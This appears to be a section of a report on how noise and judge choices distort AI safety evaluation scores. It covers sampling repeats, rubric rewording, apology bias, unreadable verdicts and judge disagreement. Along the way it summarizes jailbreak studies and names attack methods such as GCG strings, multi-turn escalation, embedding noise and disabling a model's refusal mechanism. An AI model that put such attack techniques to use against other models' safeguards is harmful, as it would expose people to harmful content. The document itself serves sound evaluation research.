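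Suppose that σ<sub>R</sub>² is 0.06, σ<sub>G</sub>² is 0.03 and the benchmark has 100 prompts. With one response and one verdict per prompt, the score has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Grading each response ten times reduces this only to 2.5 points, but sampling ten responses per prompt and grading each one once reduces it to 0.9. For a precise score, it is better to use judge calls on new responses than on regrading old ones, although each new response also requires a call to the target model. The tester still needs at least two verdicts on some responses to estimate how much of the noise comes from the judge.

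In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Microsoft researchers Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used the nested design on questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They collected three sets of responses from each of three models and graded each set three times by majority vote of three judges. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the standard deviation of the score was 0.45 points between response sets and 0.15 points between gradings of the same set. For all three models, scores varied more between response sets than between gradings, by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.1.

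Each model's nine scores come from grading three sets of responses three times each. Scores from the same set are not independent because they share the same responses, so Shaik and colleagues based their 95% intervals on the three sets. This gave ±1.11 points for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Treating the nine scores as independent would have given about ±0.3 points and made the score seem far more certain than it was.

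These results don't establish that responses are always the larger source of variation. The majority vote of three judges had already removed some grading noise. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found almost no variation between responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A good deal of variation remained after they accounted for the prompts, the responses and the average strictness of each judge, but some of it was stable disagreement between judges about particular answers rather than grading noise. Neither benchmark measures refusals, so the balance could be different for them.

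Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this "data noise" from the "prediction noise" of sampling new answers. Testers can ignore data noise when checking only whether a published score repeats on the same prompts, but not when generalizing to other harmful requests.

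### Repeated runs after fine-tuning

Response noise can also change when a developer modifies a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's refusals even if the data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how well this loss of safety can be measured. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing questions related to safety. They then sent the models the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had a trained classifier grade the responses at temperature zero. The score was the share of requests the model fulfilled.

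When the team ran the benchmark five times on each model at temperature 0.7, the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. This is likely because the originals refused many requests almost every time, whereas the fine-tuned models probably refused many of those requests closer to half the time. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama model was asked for an insult aimed at Asian students. It scolded the user in one response and wrote a xenophobic attack on the students in another.

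Fraser and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, models trained on the same data with the same settings scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82. Each seed produces a different model, so this range includes differences between models as well as response noise. With 440 requests and an average score near 0.77, sampling can give a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, and five runs of a single model would typically span less than 5 points. The training seed probably accounts for much of the nine-point range, though some of it will be luck because this was the most extreme of many comparisons.

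A developer who trains and tests one model once could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a safer method. The main result was more robust, since fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the harmfulness of both open-weight models. The target model's temperature had a less consistent effect, with average harmfulness higher at 0.7 than at zero for the Llama models but not for the Mistral ones. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that changing the temperature did not systematically raise or lower the scores. A follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the benchmark and the judge.

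### At least one success, or the average

With several responses to each request, a tester can report the average share of harmful responses or the share of requests with at least one. The choice can change the result enormously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, all three of their automated graders put the attack success rate at 0%. The team then asked each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and scored a request as a success or failure from its 100 responses:

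| How the team graded the responses | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The manual review is closer to what a reader would want to know, but it relied on one author's subjective judgment, and its result differs from the Qwen3 result by only about four requests out of 50. A large number of tries also gives a judge many chances to wrongly label a response harmful, which can raise the score.

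Still, a rate of 0% with one response is compatible with 42% or 50% after 100. If the model complies with a request with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. Even if every request had a 1% chance of success, a test with one response per request would produce no successes 61% of the time. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may refuse more reliably, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

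Converting the average into an at-least-one score requires knowing how the failures are distributed across requests. Suppose model A complies with each of 100 requests 5% of the time, while model B always complies with five of them and never with the other 95. Both have an average attack success rate of 5%, but after ten tries per request, model A has complied at least once with about 40% of the requests and model B still with 5%. Model A is more dangerous if attackers can keep trying, but the expected number of harmful responses is the same if each user asks only once. Model A's score is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points when each request is sampled once, while model B's score never changes.

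Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when they varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made the models less likely to comply with many requests, but gave them a small chance of complying with others where they had almost none before. These changes canceled out in the average, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

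Comparing the two kinds of score directly can therefore make an attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the attack methods Generation Exploitation, which scored 89%, and GCG, which scored 31%. The first score allowed a choice from 392 responses per request, but the second used only one. In their own test, they sent Llama 2 7B each original request 50 times at temperature 2.0, which succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a previous study of that model had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

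The number of responses sampled per request can change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% with a single temperature-zero response to 74.0% with all 10,000. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama looked safer than Qwen.

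Sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation, so the team also developed a shortcut. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to write it. This method, called *importance sampling*, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a hosted model usually don't have.

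Extra runs reveal fewer new failing items when most items always fail or never do. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and agent software four times. The share with at least one safety failure was 46.0% for one run, 51.0% for two and 55.0% for four. If every combination had failed independently 46% of the time, the four-run figure would have been about 91%. The flip rate, the chance that exactly one of two runs fails, is twice the 5-point increase from one run to two, or 10%.

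Some differences are large enough to show up in both the per-try and the cumulative results. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the average attack success rate over three runs of 50 requests was 50.0%, compared with 1.3% for the base model, and the share of requests with at least one success was 72%, compared with 2%. When the difference is small, a tester could pick the score or number of tries that gives the result they prefer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the number of tries before the test and reporting both results.

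## Changing the judge's instructions, answer format and parsing

More runs reduce grading noise and response noise, but the tester can't learn from them what score a different judge prompt would have produced. Rewriting the rubric, asking for a bare label instead of an explanation, or changing how the software reads the label may cause a *shared shift*, which moves many verdicts in the same direction and does not average out. The same edit can also move verdicts in both directions, leaving the average almost unchanged. To separate these effects from ordinary noise, the tester has to compare verdicts from the edited setup with verdicts from a repeat of the original setup.

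### Eight versions of one judge prompt

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, made this comparison on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the general benchmark that Ayyagari used. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, had answered every prompt once, and these answers stayed fixed. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order, at temperature zero. It chose from five labels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Yorke averaged the two verdicts on each prompt and recorded a win for one model or a tie. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the models are even.

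Yorke varied the judge prompt in three ways. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that puts accuracy first. Arena-Hard's criteria tell the judge to write its own answer first and then weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and concision. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label. The judge prompt either didn't describe the task or described it as coding assistance, which was true for 253 of the 500 prompts and false for the other 247, which were mathematics. These choices gave eight setups. Yorke ran the default setup (Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description) three times and each of the others twice, all on the same day.

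The table shows five of the eight setups. Its last column is the increase in changed outcomes beyond what unchanged repeats produce.

| Setup | Change in average score | Outcomes that differ from a default run | Outcomes that change when this setup is repeated | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | about 1 point between runs | 21.2% | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
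| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

The default setup scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 in its three runs, but any two runs gave different outcomes on about a fifth of the prompts. Most of these changes canceled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini.

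A rate of 21.2% is more than twice the highest flip rate that Ayyagari found at temperature zero. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many prompts were close, and each outcome depended on two judge calls instead of one. Reasoning probably contributed too. Repeats changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes in the four setups with reasoning, but 2.0% to 7.0% in the four without it.

#### Subtracting the noise

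The default and label-only setups gave different outcomes on 41.6% of prompts, but some of these would have differed without any change in the instructions. Repeating the default setup changed 21.2% of outcomes and repeating the label-only setup changed 5.6%, for an average of 13.4%. Subtracting this average from 41.6% leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points.

The reason for subtracting the average of both rates is easiest to see with two labels. Suppose that the judge calls a response harmful with probability *p* under one prompt and *q* under another. The probability that the two setups disagree, minus the average probability that each disagrees with itself, is

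$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

The excess is zero only if the new prompt leaves the probability unchanged, but it can be smaller than the share of items that the new prompt affects. If a prompt raised the probability of "harmful" from 50% to 100% on every item, the excess would be only 25 points. A similar formula applies to Yorke's three outcomes, so an excess of 28.2 points suggests that the label-only prompt changed the judge's outcome probabilities on at least 28% of the prompts, and probably on more.

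Part of the 28.2-point excess comes from a gain in consistency, which the formula also counts as an effect of the new prompt. When Yorke subtracted only the default setup's higher noise, the excess was still 20.5 points.

#### More repeatable, but with more ties

The label-only judge repeated its verdicts much more consistently, but it called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default. With the label-only judge, 31.4% of all prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and only 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. Better repeatability doesn't mean that the label-only judge is better, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would be useless despite having a flip rate of zero.

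With a safety rubric, a shorter prompt could similarly lead the judge to choose a middle label such as "partial compliance" more often. The missing explanation may not be the only cause of Yorke's result, because the label-only prompt also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes.

The accuracy-first criteria, by contrast, changed outcomes 6.7 points more often than repeats did but moved the average by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. A tester who checked only the average would conclude that the criteria made no difference. Adding the coding description had a smaller effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong. On the coding prompts, the excess over repeats was 2.2 points and could have been due to chance.

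One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so it was possible to check which verdict was right. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples, and o3-mini's passed them. In an earlier round in May 2026, the default judge still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The accuracy-first judge preferred the working program, but so did the default judge when Yorke repeated that setup in August. One example can't show which judge prompt is more accurate in general.

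Yorke also tried other judges with the default prompt in May. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the average by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 points more than a repeat of GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the average by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. These comparisons are less controlled than the October ones, because the judges ran with different settings and the repeat of GPT-4.1 came three months later, under a model name that was not pinned to a specific version.

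Even a one-point change can affect a model's rank when many models have similar scores. When Yorke scored the three default runs from October by Arena-Hard's own method, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. Its rank changed this much because several other models were within about two points of it.

All these figures come from coding and mathematics prompts, not safety tests, and from two closely matched models. Outcomes would probably change less often if one model were clearly better.

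### Rewording a safety policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a similar test with safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then labeled the record safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy while keeping its meaning the same. They restructured sentences, swapped in synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. For example, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" became two sentences, the first stating when sharing is acceptable. They counted a rewrite as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerates.

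They also compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, and ran the original policy three times at temperature zero to measure the noise.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an unchanged rerun | Excess after an equivalent rewrite, in points | Verdicts that changed from the strict to the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
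| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Restructuring sentences had the largest effect, changing 10.4 percentage points more of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts than reruns did. For DeepSeek, moving the exceptions had the largest effect, at 9.1 points. Each kind of equivalent rewrite changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts before the subtraction, but reruns alone changed 6.8%. For GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.6-sol, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. However, Weng and colleagues subtract only the original policy's noise, so the excess can come out too low, or negative, when a rewrite makes the judge more consistent.

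Switching to the lenient policy changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. The share of records labeled unsafe fell by 32 to 70.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, although the agents' actions were identical. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous records, so the fall would probably be smaller on ordinary data. Still, two testers who use the same judge and the same responses could report very different scores if one writes "must not" in the policy and the other writes "should avoid".

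For every judge, the change of strictness had at least four times the average effect of rewording, which doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to rewording as to real changes in a policy. They also report that 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite, and call these changes unreasonable, but this share includes ordinary noise. For GPT-5.6-sol it was 31%, even though equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and half of the main sample consisted of clear cases, so about 30% of the changes would fall in this category if they were scattered at random.

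A better test subtracts the noise on the clear cases alone. The four smaller judges still had an excess of 2.7 to 6.5 points on those cases, so rewording affected some verdicts that should have been easy.

Results for one policy may not carry over to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess with the original policy but the largest with a second one. Even irrelevant additions to the policy had some effect. When the team added version numbers and review notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of these changes must be noise.

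The effect of a rubric also depends on the model that wrote the responses. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for software agents' tool calls with a fixed program's scores. One judge's scores were 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the program's with a structured rubric than with a free-form prompt. With a different judge and target model, the gain was smaller, and on hard tasks the free-form prompt was slightly better.

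The rubric's default score mattered most when judges graded weak models. Some prompts had judges start from full marks when they had no reference answer. Changing the starting point to half marks raised agreement on hard tasks by at most 1.0 point for the three strongest target models but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. A rubric with the instruction "label the response safe unless you find a violation" could have a similar problem, because a judge that misses a violation would label the response safe.

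### Apologies in harmful responses

Judges can also react to wording in the responses that has nothing to do with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, researchers at the AI company Cohere added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response without changing the rest. One response was a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The apology doesn't make the tweets less misleading, so a judge comparing the two versions should call a tie.

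Most of the 11 judges preferred the version with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's share of wins minus its share of losses was close to 98%. This often-quoted figure comes from pairs that were identical apart from the apology. In a more realistic test, the researchers paired responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. That model's win rate rose by up to 15 points, but it fell by 8 points when Command R was the judge.

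Running the judge again would not reveal this problem. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs at temperature zero, but win rates moved by only 0.5 points, whereas the apology moved them by 15 points. A tester could therefore report a very precise average that mostly reflects which model apologizes more.

The order of the responses had an even larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points, but a tester can largely cancel it by judging each pair in both orders, as Yorke did. The effect of apologies is harder to remove, and a panel of three judges with opposing biases only reduced it. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. The study also tested only comparisons between two responses, so it doesn't show how much an apology would change an attack success rate.

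### Translations, paraphrases and agreement by chance

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested larger changes of wording in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). They generated responses to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and to 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. They translated the requests and responses from English into five languages and wrote ten paraphrases of each advice response. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, including whether the response was safe and whether it contained enough warnings.

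Verdicts changed between versions that were meant to have the same content. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched in 87.3% of comparisons between languages and 77.9% between paraphrases. In one case, it labeled a Hindi translation unsafe because the translation lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe although the original lacked them too.

These changes can't all be attributed to the wording. The judges ran at their default temperatures, and the study didn't repeat any grading with nothing changed to measure the random variation. Some paraphrases also made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could reasonably affect whether it is safe.

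The study's clearest lesson is about how to measure agreement. Command-A's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages 98.67% of the time, which sounds excellent, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, barely above chance level. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80.04% of the time, but its alpha was 0.58. The reason is that Command-A gave nearly every response the same label. Alpha compares the disagreement in the data, *D<sub>o</sub>*, with the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random, *D<sub>e</sub>*:

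$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose that a judge grades 100 responses in English and again in French. In both columns of this table, it changes its mind about two of them, once in each direction:

| | Almost all labeled safe | Half labeled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both languages | 98 | 49 |
| Unsafe in both languages | 0 | 49 |
| Different labels | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
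| Agreement expected by chance | 98% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | about 0 | 0.96 |

When almost all labels are "safe", a judge that assigned its few "unsafe" labels at random would also reach 98% agreement. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognize an unsafe response. Alpha is undefined if every label is the same, because the expected disagreement is zero. This happened with GPT-4o mini, which labeled every advice response safe in all six languages.

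A score can be stable even when alpha is low. In the left column, the judge labels 1% of the responses unsafe in each language, so the two scores are identical. But it flags a different response in each language, which matters to anyone who plans to review the flagged responses by hand. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both raw agreement and a measure that corrects for chance.

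Agreement was higher when the harm was more obvious. On the violence requests, the alphas for safety ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 for four of the six judges, but were 0.50 for GPT-4o mini and 0.37 for Command-A. The responses to these requests included many refusals, so the labels were also more mixed.

### Verdicts that the software can't read

Yorke's parser records the last label in brackets, because a judge's reasoning may mention other labels before its final answer. The parser failed on four of 17,000 outputs in the October runs. In May, it failed on 18 of Gemini's outputs. Eight of these had reached the length limit, four ended in very long stretches of blank space, and six were of ordinary length but had no label in brackets.

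In a pilot study, Ayyagari could not read about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's output sometimes ran past a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off the verdict at the end. A normal explanation takes only a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari thinks the model got stuck repeating itself, probably because the study gave it the smallest possible reasoning budget.

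The solution was *structured output*, in which the service makes the judge fill in a form. The form had a field for the explanation, then a field for the verdict that accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". The failures almost disappeared, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main study were valid. But a fixed format can affect a model's reasoning, so a tester who switches to structured output mid-project should compare the new scores with the old ones before combining them.

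If some verdicts remain unreadable, the score depends on what the tester does with them. Suppose that a judge grades 1,000 responses and the software can read 760 verdicts, of which 190 are "harmful":

| Rule for the 240 unread verdicts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 25% |
| Count them as safe | 19% |
| Count them as harmful | 43% |

If the software could read every verdict, the score could be anywhere from 19% to 43%. The width of this range always equals the share of verdicts the software can't read, so with 0.2% unread, the choice of rule could change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

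Dropping verdicts the software can't read keeps the score accurate only if the judge would have called those responses harmful as often as the rest. A judge might refuse to grade the worst responses, and dropping those makes the target model look safer than it is. Counting unreadable verdicts as safe is worse, because it lowers the harm score of any model whose responses are hard to grade. If two models each comply with 25% of requests, but the software can read every verdict on one and only 76% of those on the other, the first scores 25% and the second 19%. Repeating the test would reproduce this six-point gap.

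How unreadable verdicts are counted can also change conclusions about the judges themselves. Weng and colleagues excluded them from their main figure for Gemini 3 Flash, which was 7.6 points. Counting 153 comparisons with unreadable output as changed verdicts raises that figure to 26.6 points.

### The format of the question

Multiple-choice safety tests don't need a judge, but the software still has to extract the target model's answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) counted an answer as incorrect if the software could not extract it. In one experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions with and without the answer options. Without them, the average safety score was 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy.

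A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gap combines the effects of question format and grading method. The models may not have behaved more safely when they answered freely. The grading method alone can make a large difference. Gringras found that replacing the judge with a search for refusal phrases would have changed four out of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

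## Changing the judge model or its version

Changing the judge model can also cause a shared shift. Researchers measure this by giving the same saved responses to several judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) did this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which funded the study.

### Where the variation in AILuminate scores comes from

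Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from four target models, with several judge prompts and temperatures and with repeated verdicts. A *variance decomposition* then splits the variation among its sources. In simplified form, the verdict of judge *j* on response *i* is

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\lambda_j+(\alpha\lambda)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and α<sub>i</sub> is how harmful the judges in general find response *i*. The judge's *main effect*, λ<sub>j</sub>, is how much stricter or more lenient judge *j* is on average. The *interaction*, (αλ)<sub>ij</sub>, is how far the judge departs from its usual strictness on this particular response, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the remaining noise. For an average over *N* responses and *M* judges, the variances of these parts add up:

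$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{NM}+\dots$$

The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score.

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge-by-item interaction | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-prompt interaction | 12.4% |
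| Each remaining source | under 5% |

The three judge-related shares total 73%, and that total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Noise between repeated verdicts contributed less than 0.5%, so re-running a single judge would have revealed almost none of the uncertainty.

A larger benchmark doesn't solve this problem. With ten times as many items, the second and third shares in the table would shrink to a tenth of their size, but the first would not shrink. The judge's main effect would then make up roughly 70% of the remaining variance. Adding judges is more effective. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%.

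These shares don't show how many points the score would move if the judge changed. About 94% of the items were plainly safe, and the variation was concentrated in the other 6%, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Those were only eight or nine responses, so another sample could give quite different shares.

### What the judge does to a comparison

A main effect cancels out if the same judge grades both target models. It matters when two developers use different judges, or when one developer changes judges between releases. An interaction between the judge and the target model does not cancel out, because the judge is stricter with one model's responses than with the other's. In this invented example, judge B differs from judge A only by a main effect, while judge C also treats the two models differently:

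| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Judge B | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Judge C | 9% | 11% | −2 points |

If a tester grades model 1 with judge B and model 2 with judge A, model 1 looks 3 points safer, although either judge would rank it as less safe than model 2 if it graded both.

A judge's quirks on individual responses average out over many items only if they are unrelated to which model wrote the response. For example, a judge that counts jokes as harmful will raise the score of any model that often answers harmful requests with a joke. Messing's analysis doesn't estimate interactions between judges and target models, so it can't show how often a new judge would reverse a ranking.

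### The same responses, very different scores

Changing the judge can change a measured attack success rate by a factor of about 15. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, by adding random noise to its numerical representation of each harmful request. The model wrote 12 million responses. The success rate per response was 0.044 when judged by the safety classifier Granite Guardian and 0.003 when judged by HarmBench's classifier.

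In a further batch of 4 million responses, HarmBench's classifier flagged 11,210 as harmful. Granite Guardian passed 6,118 of those, so HarmBench's classifier was not simply a stricter version of Granite Guardian.

The ranking of two target models also depended on the judge. Biroli's fitted values imply that, for a typical request, an attack succeeds in 4.6% of tries on the 3B model and 1.2% on the 7B model when Granite Guardian is the judge. With HarmBench's classifier, the rates are 0.15% and 0.23%, so the 3B model looks more resistant. Only the judge changed between the two rankings, but neither shows which model is safer because Biroli used a different noise level for each model.

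#### Success that three judges accept

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. They compared the success rate according to each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges all had to agree. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Attack | Own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% |
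| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Requiring judges to agree tends to lower any score, just as requiring ten "harmful" verdicts from one judge does, so the differences in how far attacks' scores drop are more informative than the drops themselves. X-Teaming and Foot-In-The-Door scored about one point apart with their own judges but 55 points apart when all three judges had to agree.

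The judge's feedback also helps decide whether these attacks continue. With a lenient judge, a conversation may end before the target model produces anything that a stricter judge would count as a successful attack. Foot-In-The-Door might therefore score more than 17.6% if a stricter judge were used during the attack as well as for the final grading.

#### A content guard as the judge

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two judges to grade 310,000 responses to disguised harmful requests. The judges were WildGuard, a classifier that looks for harmful content or intent, and GPT-5 mini, which used HarmBench's rubric to judge whether the response completes the harmful task. They report that WildGuard inflated apparent success by 41% to 68% on attacks that encode the request, for example as part of a computer program.

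These are relative increases. Against Llama 3.1 8B with a defense that paraphrases requests, the success rate per response was 32.6% with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 54.8% with WildGuard, an increase of 22 points, or 68%. The relative gap could be even larger for requests disguised with scrambled letters and random capitals, where the rate rose from 3.7% to 16.5% with the same model and defense.

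According to the team, WildGuard reacts to harmful intent even when the response merely repeats it. A model may complete a program that contains the harmful request as text without adding anything harmful, and WildGuard still flags the response.

The two judges, GPT-5 mini and WildGuard, agreed on 87.6% of individual responses, but the gap between their scores could grow when the score was the percentage of requests with at least one success in 100 tries. In one case, GPT-5 mini gave a score of 54% and WildGuard gave 94%. WildGuard gave the higher score in 16 of the 17 test conditions where these scores differed by at least 5 points.

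### Judges that answer different questions

Calling WildGuard's score "inflated" assumes that success means completing the task. A company that wants to keep any discussion of weapons out of a children's app might prefer WildGuard's criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must define success first, and they treat the judge as an often imperfect way of applying that definition.

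Many researchers skip this step. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and 18 left the definition to the grading model. Common graders check quite different things:

| Grader | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Whether the response contains a listed phrase |
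| HarmBench's classifier | Whether the response is a clear instance of the requested behavior |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether the text is unsafe |
| OpenAI Moderation | Whether the response, read without the request, falls into a listed category of harm |

In one of the team's examples, a user asked for fake news, and the model wrote something like a news story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The story was absurd, and nobody was likely to believe it. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as a parody and did not count it as misinformation.

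Wan and colleagues had eight graders score the same 1,040 responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to requests modified by GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the target model. All eight graders judged 918 responses to be failed attacks and 10 to be successful ones. They disagreed on the other 112, so each grader's score depended mostly on those responses.

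Six graders put the two target models within one point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which was more vulnerable. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama 2 an attack success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, a gap that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons, while HarmBench's classifier rejected several of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews that a human annotator counted as successes. Errors like these, which depend on the target model, can reverse a comparison even when the same judge grades both models.

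The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a rating of 3 or higher counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Large differences between attacks remained under all these choices. With every grader, an attack that disables the model's internal refusal mechanism had a success rate between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than GCG's.

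#### A strict judge or a strict prompt?

The effect of a judge model is easy to confuse with the effect of its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests and divided 12 judge prompts among three judges. The average share of harmful verdicts was 14.2% for GLM-5, 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so GLM-5 looks strictest.

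GLM-5, however, used different prompts from the other two. In Zhang's main experiment, Sonnet graded the same responses with all 12 prompts, and averaging its published rates over each group of prompts allows a fairer comparison:

| Prompts | Sonnet 4.6 | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| The four used by MiniMax M2 | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| The four used by GLM-5 | 17.0% | 14.2% |

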